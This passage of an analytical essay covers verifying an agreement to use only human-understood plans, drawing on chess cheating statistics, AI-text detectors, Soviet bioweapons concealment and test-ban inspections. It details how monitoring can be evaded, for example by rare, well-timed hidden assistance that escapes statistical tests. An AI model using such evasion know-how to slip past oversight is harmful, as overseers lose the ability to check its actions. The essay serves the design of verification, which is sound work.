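The inspector therefore has to show that something did not happen. As Harack and colleagues explain, a state can easily prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one may take a lot of evidence. It can give a credible account of what a known team does, but can hardly show that no other team exists. Similarly, an honest grid operator could open the files on all 1,000 of its plans and still be unable to prove that it had no others.

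Inspectors usually have the other side declare its activities, then check the declarations for omissions and contradictions. For opaque plans, this means looking for actions or results that don't fit the recorded plans.

### Help from a chess engine

The best measurements of how hard it is to detect hidden advice come from chess. A cheat needs hardly any equipment. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international master, told the Los Angeles Times in *A top expert on chess cheating explains how AI has transformed human play* (2022) that ordinary code on a smartphone "can destroy any human player on the planet". Investigators have advantages too, including a complete record of the moves and millions of other games for comparison.

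*Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) describes the method Regan uses to advise the International Chess Federation (FIDE). A quick screening counts how often a player chose the same move as a chess engine and measures how much worse the player's other moves were. The full test then uses the player's rating to estimate the probability that they would choose each legal move in each position. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's moves gives the number of them that an honest player of that strength would be expected to find. The result is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the player's actual performance exceeds that expectation.

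Suppose the model predicts that a player will match the engine on 50 moves out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5, and the player matches it on 70. The z-score is 4, and an honest player would do that well about once in 31,574 attempts. Regan guesses that only one player in 5,000 to 10,000 cheats in face-to-face games. At the lower rate, 30,000 players would include three cheats and about one honest player with a z-score of at least 4. Even if the test caught all three cheats, about one in four players with that score would be honest. Regan wants a z-score of at least 5 for a face-to-face case that rests on statistics alone. Online, where he thinks one player in 50 to 100 cheats, a score of 4 is much stronger evidence.

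Matching the engine isn't suspicious when there is only one sensible move. During the 2006 world championship, Vladimir Kramnik's opponents complained that more than 80% of his moves in one game matched the best engine of the time. According to ChessBase, Regan confirmed the figure but found that many of the moves were forced, and that the match rate was quite normal without them. In a later case, FIDE's ethics commission likewise wrote that matching an engine's top choices does not prove cheating.

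The method's best-known use came after Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann in September 2022. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and later accused Niemann of cheating. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. TarjeiJS reports in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling* that Regan analysed that tournament and 13 others Niemann had played in person over the previous three years, and found no statistical evidence of cheating. Chess.com, which was a party to the dispute, had said that Niemann probably cheated in more than 100 online games. Regan's estimate was 32 to 55.

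In an earlier interview with ChessBase, Regan had said that nothing in Niemann's play over the previous two years, online or in person, gave reason to suspect him. The two findings are compatible, because the online games that FIDE's commission singled out were from 2017 and August 2020, before the period Regan's statement covered.

Carlsen's defence also raised the method's main weakness, which is that it can't catch a player who cheats on one move per game. Regan acknowledges this, and roughly estimates that a cheat would have to use an engine for three moves per game, over six to nine rounds, to have a fair chance of being caught. FIDE's ethics commission agreed that statistics are very unlikely to expose a single assisted move by a top grandmaster, according to ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros*.

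Outside help with a single move can make a large difference in chess. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, had two chess programs of ordinary club strength play each other, while a program stronger than any human occasionally chose a move for one of them. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Without help, the assisted side averaged 0.51. One well-timed move raised this to 0.71, and two raised it to 0.82. Five moves at random times raised it only to 0.59, so most of the benefit came from getting help at the right moment. Keren has not yet tested people, who may gain more or less than these programs did.

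Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, tried to improve detection by looking at when a player's good moves occur. Honest players tend to make more mistakes when a position gets complicated, so play that improves just after it gets complicated is suspicious. Their test adds up the evidence from game to game. They tried it on simulated players over matches of 40 games, with these results:

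| Assisted moves in each 40-move game | Chance that the test catches the player |
| --- | --- |
| 5 or fewer | Almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

In a related simulation, the test raised no false alarms in 400 honest matches, so somebody who uses an engine for half of their moves is easy to catch without accusing honest players. But two well-chosen engine moves greatly changed the results in Keren's experiment, and this test would almost never detect five. The two studies simulated different players, so their numbers can't be combined exactly, but occasional help seems to provide most of the benefit with little of the risk of being caught.

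A grid operator that acted on an opaque plan every day might leave a pattern in its results, but probably not if it did so only five times a year, when the stakes were highest. Its inspector would also have far less to compare against than Regan has, because no engine is universally accepted as the standard for running a grid, and an operator makes too few comparable decisions to establish a baseline for honest operation.

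### AI text under a person's name

The operator's engineers have to write down their plans and reasons, so an inspector could try to detect AI-written text in them. Recent studies suggest many people present such text as their own. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran an AI detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. The detector flagged about 9% as partly or entirely AI-written. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles and found no disclosure of AI use in 96.5% of them.

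Opinion pieces in three leading newspapers were 6.4 times as likely as their news articles to contain text that the detector flagged, and many of the flagged pieces carried the names of prominent public figures. If the detector was right about those pieces, even people with a reputation to protect will publish machine-written text under their own names.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) gives some idea of how often such a detector is wrong. The detector flagged 11.2% of medical papers in March 2025. Before AI writing tools became popular, it flagged up to 2.2% of papers per month, and these were presumably false alarms. It flagged only 40% of papers whose authors said they had used AI.

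Suppose the detector flags 2% of human-written papers and 40% of papers that contain AI text. For it to flag 11.2% of all papers, about 24% must contain AI text. If it instead catches every paper with AI text, the share is only about 9%. In both cases, roughly one flagged paper in six or seven contains no AI text. The 40% may understate the detector's ability, since AI may have been used only to polish a few sentences in some of those papers.

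*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) goes further and argues that a duty to disclose AI use is unenforceable, because no method can reliably tell AI text from human text after the fact. It cites detectors that wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written. That evidence dates from 2023, and detectors have probably improved since, but unfair accusations would be a serious danger for an inspector from a state with a different language.

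Even a perfect detector would be of limited use to the grid inspector. It would miss an engineer who got the relay settings from an AI system and wrote the reasons unaided. It would also flag a reviewer who understood a plan well but had an AI system tidy the wording. Chess forbids engine help during a game, but the promise allows help with wording. A flagged explanation, like a copied one, is therefore only a reason to test the reviewer.

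### A ban that depended on purpose

States have already tried to enforce a ban that outsiders could not check by looking at the work. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids biological weapons but allows research and production for defence. A laboratory that grows a dangerous virus may be making a vaccine or a weapon, and much of the work is the same for both.

Harack and colleagues write that the convention has no verification protocol partly because this distinction is so fine. Inspectors would have had to collect information on civilian biotechnology, possibly including trade secrets. The great powers also thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security.

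The Soviet Union signed the convention while expanding its weapons programme. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes how the government gave every secret activity a "legend", a cover story that gave the work a peaceful or defensive purpose. Much of the research was hidden within Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation. An outsider who learned that one of its institutes was working on a virus would hear that it was developing a vaccine, while a curious local official would hear that the work was secret because it was for defence.

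The cover was convincing partly because real defensive work was going on. A network of Soviet institutes protected the public from plague and other dangerous diseases, and was also responsible for defence against biological attack. Its scientists had orders to tell the weapons programme about especially virulent strains they found in the field. The same study of a microbe could therefore serve both defence and weapons development, and its author might know of only one of these uses. Zilinskas writes that most people in the weapons programme did not know what their work was ultimately for, so even an honest interview with one of them might have revealed nothing.

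Western intelligence did poorly at assessing the Soviet biological weapons programme. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the intelligence from 1970 to 1979 "meager and often of dubious value". The breakthrough came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist from Biopreparat, sought asylum at the British embassy in Paris. He revealed that the programme was ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, who defected in 1992, describes in *Biohazard* a network of more than forty sites in Russia and Kazakhstan.

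The programme had dozens of sites, yet its scale became known only when a defector revealed it 17 years after the convention was signed. Secret use of opaque plans would need no special buildings and perhaps only three people, based on the earlier estimates of who would know.

In the late 1960s, the United States spread false information implying that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas think this may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating. A state that hints at having AI strategies too clever for anyone to follow, perhaps just to impress a rival, could damage an agreement on comprehensible plans in the same way.

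The Soviet Union could keep its weapons in storage, but an opaque plan is of little use until somebody carries it out. Its effects may then be visible from outside, which gives the grid inspector an advantage.

### Results that the recorded plans don't explain

An inspector could begin by working out what the operator's recorded plans should have achieved. Suppose a simulation of those plans, using the year's actual weather and demand, shows that they should have cut the energy lost in transmission by 2%, but the meters show a cut of 5%. Something missing from the simulation must account for the other three percentage points, and an undeclared plan is only one possibility.

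The operator may have installed better cables, or the simulator may be wrong about how much energy an old transformer wastes. The inspector can check both by examining the equipment and correcting the simulation. If this removes the gap, the inspector no longer has reason to be suspicious.

Luck is harder to rule out from one year of results than from several. If an operator has a one in 20 chance of doing this well by luck in any year, it has a one in 8,000 chance of doing so three years running, provided that the years are independent. But an inspector who tracks 20 independent measures of performance should expect, on average, one of them to look this good by luck each year. The inspector should therefore choose a few measures in advance, and if any other measure shows a surprise, watch it the next year.

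Repeated success does not help distinguish skill from hidden AI use, because skill also lasts from year to year. But a skilled engineer can usually explain how they found a solution and solve a similar problem under supervision. The inspector could ask the engineer who submitted the relay settings to work out settings for another part of the grid, using the simulator but no AI. A single failure would prove little, because people have bad days and some good ideas are hard to repeat. If the engineer also couldn't explain the original settings, the inspector would have good reason to investigate further.

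The inspector could also borrow Regan's approach and ask several leading AI models what they would have done in the operator's position. Agreement would mean little if a line had failed and there was only one safe way to restore power, so only decisions with several reasonable options should count. Even then, good engineers and good models will often agree because both are right. A match is stronger evidence of concealed use when the models consistently recommend a choice that looks odd to independent engineers but turns out well.

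Turk and Polson's idea of looking at timing would probably work less well on an organisation. A chess player who suddenly improves in difficult positions is suspicious, but a well-run grid operator gives its hardest problems to its best engineers, so its decisions might also improve when problems get harder, without hidden help.

### Actions that fit together too well

A hidden plan may also show up as several actions that look unrelated but serve a single purpose. Suppose that in one week in October, the operator moves a repair crew north, borrows a spare transformer and postpones work on two power lines. Each action has a sensible explanation in the files. In November a storm hits the north, and the operator restores power in a quarter of the usual time. The inspector finds no document that connects the three decisions.

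Several unusual actions close together could still be a coincidence. If an operator takes 20 unusual actions a year in randomly chosen weeks, there is about a 30% chance that at least three fall in the same week. An inspector who reviews several years of records will probably find such a cluster and can easily imagine a plan behind it.

A more likely explanation is that the decisions had a common cause, such as a long-range weather forecast that all three managers had read. People also coordinate by phone or over lunch without writing anything down. The inspector can interview the managers separately and ask what each knew about the others' decisions. If all three mention the forecast and it was available that week, it probably explains the decisions. If each says that an instruction came from above, and nobody above them can explain it, the inspector has found a link between the decisions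 that the separate files did not show.

The case would be stronger if the cluster served a purpose that ordinary explanations did not account for. For example, the three actions might help only if a particular substation failed, and that substation might then fail a month later. The inspector would want to know why anyone had prepared for only that failure.

### Intelligence and defectors

Intelligence services might intercept a message in which a manager tells an engineer to follow the model's advice and say nothing. This would be much more direct evidence than a year of good grid performance, but "follow the model" might refer to a plan that reviewers had already approved. A state may also be unwilling to reveal how it got the message, which makes it hard for the other side to answer the charge. It could still use the message to choose which records to inspect. Failing to intercept any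 such messages should give little reassurance, since in the Soviet case Western services missed most of a very large programme.

Defectors can explain what the documents meant and who knew about them, but they may hold a grudge, want a reward or repeat rumours about work they never saw. Leitenberg and Zilinskas had to separate facts about the Soviet programme from error and fabrication. They concluded, for example, that the Soviet Union never completed a system for delivering biological bomblets with its SS-18 missile.

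The inspector should therefore ask a defector from the grid operator for details that others can check, such as the date of a hidden plan, the substations it affected and the people who discussed it. An independent record at a substation could confirm that a relay setting changed when the defector said it did. It could not confirm that an AI system chose the setting or that nobody understood why.

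### Raising a suspicion without making an accusation

Weak signs can support each other. Regan argues that if officials find a phone on a chess player during a game, a much lower z-score is enough to make cheating likely, perhaps even 2.5, which honest players reach about once in 161 attempts. The phone counts as evidence because few honest players carry one during games and because it is a means of cheating. Regan says that counting a player's green shoes as evidence would be selection bias, however rare they are. Similarly, an undeclared AI account on an engineer's work computer would make surprising results more suspicious, but the engineer's habit of working late should not.

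False accusations also do harm. Kramnik, himself under suspicion in 2006, later faced a FIDE disciplinary case over unfounded cheating accusations against others, according to FIDE (2026). Between rival states, a false accusation could end the agreement, and a state that expected to be falsely accused might decide it had little to gain from complying.

FIDE's handling of the Carlsen case offers a better model. Its *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* found that Niemann had not cheated in face-to-face games but that Carlsen had reasonable grounds for suspicion. FIDE fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament and said he should have complained confidentially to the organisers instead. The two states could use a similar procedure, in which the inspector privately describes an unexplained result and the operator has, say, 30 days to account for it. An honest operator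 could then point to the weather forecast or the new cables before anyone accused it of cheating.

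## Deciding whether the evidence is good enough

No inspection will prove that the grid operator's reviewers understood every plan, so the two states have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Under the standard that arms-control negotiators call adequate verification, a state should be able to detect a breach before the breach gives the other side a decisive advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the American version, which requires the United States to be able to detect "militarily significant violations in time to respond". International nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) describes their core task as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material.

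This standard tolerates small breaches. In *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, a 1985 book for the peace research institute SIPRI, Krass ties that tolerance to the belief that a few extra weapons change little when both sides already have huge arsenals. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, the Reagan administration replaced the standard with a stricter test of "effective" verification, which emphasized on-site inspection more. Krass attributed the stricter test to a belief that even a marginal lead was worth having, and considered only the older standard workable.

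A single opaque plan can matter far more than a single extra missile. The AI company followed its model's advice and moved half of its computing power to a new research programme. If the programme takes a year to produce a better model, an inspector who discovers the decision after three months leaves the rival nine months to respond. At the grid operator, a bad relay setting may do nothing until a line fails months later, but a switching plan can black out a neighbour's cities within seconds. An inspector can catch such a plan in time only by testing the reviewer before the control room acts. If the operator never declares the plan, the inspector can only hope that the risk of being caught later deters the operator.

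The time available to find a breach can also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two countries, one of them six months behind. With Gan's illustrative figures, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it started on the first day of the pause. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, it would need 8.6 months if it started a year in, and 5.7 months if it started two years in. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

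### What an inspection changes

Suppose the rival state thinks there is a 10% chance that the grid operator is cheating. Its inspection catches 30% of cheats and raises a false alarm about 5% of compliant operators. Out of 1,000 operators in this position, 100 would be cheating and 900 would be compliant. The inspection would raise an alarm about 30 cheats and 45 compliant operators, so an alarm raises the chance of cheating from 10% to 40%. It would raise no alarm about the other 70 cheats and 855 compliant operators, so a clean result lowers the chance to about 7.6%.

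The clean result is weak evidence that the operator is honest, because most cheats pass too. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on justifying confidence in systems, recommends weighing evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. By that measure, an alarm is more informative than a pass, because a cheat is six times as likely as an honest operator to set off the alarm and about three-quarters as likely to pass.

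A second inspection with the same error rates helps if it is independent of the first. This means that a cheat who passes the first is no more likely than any other cheat to pass the second, and that false alarms are equally unconnected. The same 1,000 operators would then divide as follows, rounded to whole operators:

| Results of the two inspections | Cheats | Honest operators | Chance that the operator is cheating |
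| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both clean | 49 | 812 | 5.7% |
| One alarm | 42 | 86 | 33% |
| Two alarms | 9 | 2 | 80% |

Now suppose that both inspectors read the same command log. If the control room forged it, both will probably miss the forgery, and if a faulty clock made an innocent command look suspicious, both will raise the alarm. In the extreme case, the second result always matches the first, so two alarms still mean only a 40% chance of cheating. A rival that treated the alarms as independent would put the chance at 80%, and three in five of its accusations would be wrong.

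This kind of overlap is easy to miss when the methods have different names. The comprehension test and the search for unexplained results may both depend on the operator's simulator. Even the six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" overlap, because interviews, whistleblower programmes and much intelligence work all rely on the same staff.

A second method also has to cover the same kind of cheating. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose the inspection catches 90% of altered plans and 30% of unread approvals, but only 5% of plans that an engineer got from an AI system at home. An operator that knows this will cheat by having an engineer get plans that way. Since the inspection also wrongly accuses 5% of honest operators, a clean result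 would leave the rival's estimate unchanged at 10%.

Repeating inspections builds confidence slowly. With the original error rates, an inspector would need eight independent clean results to bring the chance of cheating below 1%. By then, about a third of honest operators would have had at least one false alarm.

The starting figure also matters, and nobody can measure it. A more suspicious government that began at 50% would still be at 42% after a clean inspection. Krass warned that states tend to use evidence to reinforce what they already believe. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported excellent compliance with the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet strategic weapons, but the Reagan administration rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

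### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would need to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. According to a chronology in TIME, the Soviet Union had offered three visits a year in 1960, when the Americans suggested 20, and then withdrew the offer in 1961. The Arms Control Association says the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev accepted inspections again in December 1962, but no more than two or three. In a letter published by The American Presidency Project, President Kennedy replied that the United States had already come down from between 12 and 20 to between eight and ten. The United States soon came down to seven, but the two sides remained deadlocked.

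That March, The Harvard Crimson argued that the difference between three and seven inspections could not have "a qualitative significance" for either country. This seems too strong. Suppose 40 tremors a year remained unexplained and five of them were secret tests. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have a 34% chance of visiting at least one test site with three visits, and 64% with seven. But if only one tremor were a secret test, the chances would be 7.5% and 17.5%, so neither number would have satisfied a government that wanted to rule out a single test.

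In a secret memorandum to Kennedy, his science adviser, Wiesner, suggested a way around the deadlock. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in Kamchatka and the Kurile Islands, remote areas with few military secrets. The Americans could accept 15 visits over five years anywhere in the Soviet Union, which matched Khrushchev's three a year, and ask for another ten in the Kuriles alone. If they could use up to four of the general visits and three of the Kurile visits each year, they could still make seven in a year when they were worried. The grid inspector could use a similar quota, with extra visits to substations that have many unexplained changes but reveal little about the rest of the grid.

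In April, the American and British ambassadors reportedly offered about 30 visits over seven years, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. That offer did not settle the matter either, and the treaty the three governments signed that summer left out underground tests, which removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains.

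Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, uses this episode as a warning for people who design limits on AI. The numbers three and seven were each a government's political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept, and neither came from a technical expert. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, expects negotiators on AI to get caught in a loop. A state restricts access because it fears espionage, which leaves doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the agreement in the other state then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the first state's fear of espionage.

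Opponents of a full test ban had a real technical objection, because a bomb in a large enough underground cavity produces a weaker seismic signal. Nobody knew how practical this would be, but critics could assume that everything would go well for the cheat and conclude that no ban was verifiable. Daley recommends that the parties test their methods together before their positions harden, and state the remaining uncertainty openly. For the grid agreement, they could try the comprehension test on volunteers, after secretly telling some of them to approve plans without reading them. The 30% and 5% in the example would then be measured, at least for that kind of cheating.

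Daley was writing about large training runs. An inspector can observe much less when checking a promise about plans, so politicians would have more uncertainty to argue about.

### Acting on an ambiguous finding

A 40% chance of cheating is too high to ignore and too low to justify an accusation. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. If a relay setting matched no recorded plan, the grid inspector could apply them like this:

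1. Ask the operator to explain the setting.
2. Investigate that substation and the people responsible for it, with more interviews and a larger sample of records.
3. Ask for access that the agreement does not normally allow, such as reading the planning model's full chain of thought.
4. Demand that the operator stop using the planning model until the investigation ends.
5. Impose part of a penalty, so that the operator can't commit a serious breach through many small, ambiguous ones.

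The second step is expensive for the operator too, which gives the operator a reason to keep good records. The fourth step is practical only if the operator's engineers can still run the grid without the model, so the two states should require them to practise doing so.

Most ambiguous findings should go no further than the second step. The United States and the Soviet Union set up consultative bodies where they could raise questions about compliance, and the UN's disarmament research institute judges that this approach worked (UNIDIR, 2019). Krass wanted such bodies to consist of experts whose only purpose was to preserve the agreement, and wanted both sides to make no formal charge until the experts had finished.

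Negotiators have given less thought to how to respond once a violation is detected. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* calls effective responses to violations "probably the weakest aspect" of verification regimes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify AI agreements, covers detection but doesn't specify a response. Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to each other's markets.

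The most obvious penalty, for the rival to start using opaque plans too, is a poor one because it would expose the rival's own grid to the accidents it signed the agreement to avoid. The operator might therefore not believe the threat. Gan argues more generally that a threat to resume a race is credible only if resuming it would recover a strategic position worth the added cost and danger.

### What the two states could settle for

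A narrower agreement would be easier to check. If it covered only the 100 plans a year that change relay settings, an inspector who checked 60 of them would have a 60% chance of drawing a single bad one, compared with 6% if the bad one could be any of 1,000. But the operator would then have an incentive to classify risky plans as routine, so the inspector would also have to sample the excluded plans to check that they were classified correctly. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out the tests that were hardest to check. Two AI companies that did the same would probably leave out research and strategy plans, which matter most to them.

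The states could also allow inspections at a few hours' notice, which would leave less time to coach reviewers or fake paperwork. But Krass took as given that no state will knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. An operator hiding a violation would therefore keep the inspectors out, so short-notice visits are of little use unless a refusal has consequences.

Under nuclear safeguards, a state that refuses to submit to safeguards is in noncompliance, as Panda explains. Baker and colleagues describe two ways of applying this to AI. The parties could presume that a refusal hides a real violation, or they could treat the refusal itself as a procedural breach. The second seems better for the grid. An operator might turn inspectors away during a storm because it needs everyone in the control room, which would not be evidence about whether its reviewers understand the plans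 they review. The agreement could permit a delay of 24 hours for such emergencies and treat anything longer as a procedural breach. The rival could still count a refusal as evidence of cheating. If cheats refuse six times as often as honest operators, a refusal is as strong a sign of cheating as the alarm in the earlier example.

Even with all these measures, the two states could only partly check the promise. They could sign it anyway, or decide that such a promise is worse than none.

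### Whether a partial check is worth having

Western governments took the second view during the test-ban talks. They thought an agreement without rigorous controls would set a bad precedent, according to ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) likewise predicts that AI arms control will fail unless commitments can be checked. Krass, who was much more favourable to arms control, also warned that too much emphasis on building confidence can make one side complacent and tempt the other to stretch the limits.

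In the grid case, officials might hear that the operator passed and treat a 7.6% chance of cheating as zero. If the rival then stopped preparing for a blackout, it could be less safe than with no agreement. The rival would also be paying for two days of review per plan while the operator saved that money.

On the other side, inspections can deter a cheat that they would probably fail to catch. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if it escapes detection in time, and 1.0 if it does not, because the other then resumes the race. If *p* is the chance of timely detection, then

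> expected payoff from cheating = 3.2 − 2.2*p*

This falls to 2.5 when *p* is about 32%, so at any higher chance of detection, cheating is worth less than keeping the promise. Gan assumes that every finding is true. If false alarms also led 5% of honest countries into a race, keeping the promise would be worth a little less, and deterrence would need a detection rate of about 35%. An inspection that catches 30% of cheats falls just short. Two independent ones would catch 51%, which is enough even with their extra false alarms.

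The payoffs are invented, and they describe a pause in AI development rather than a promise about plans. Deterrence can also fail, and a country that cheats anyway at the 32% threshold has a 68% chance of success. In the same example, reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. If both countries were equally advanced and even the smallest lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

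Partial checks may also make better ones possible. Daley recounts how an international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. Harack and colleagues expect early work on AI verification to reduce the costs and security concerns hindering later agreements. A grid operator that was used to sealing its records and testing its reviewers would find a stricter agreement much easier to accept.

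A partial check is easiest to justify when keeping the promise benefits a party whatever its rival does. A state whose engineers understand their repair plans should have fewer accidents on its own grid even if the other side cheats, so it could accept a partial check if it kept its own defences against a blackout. Two AI companies competing for a decisive lead have much less reason to accept one, because a company that kept the promise might lose everything to a rival that cheated. Every inspection report should state what share of cheating the inspection would have missed, so that readers don't mistake a clean result for proof of compliance.
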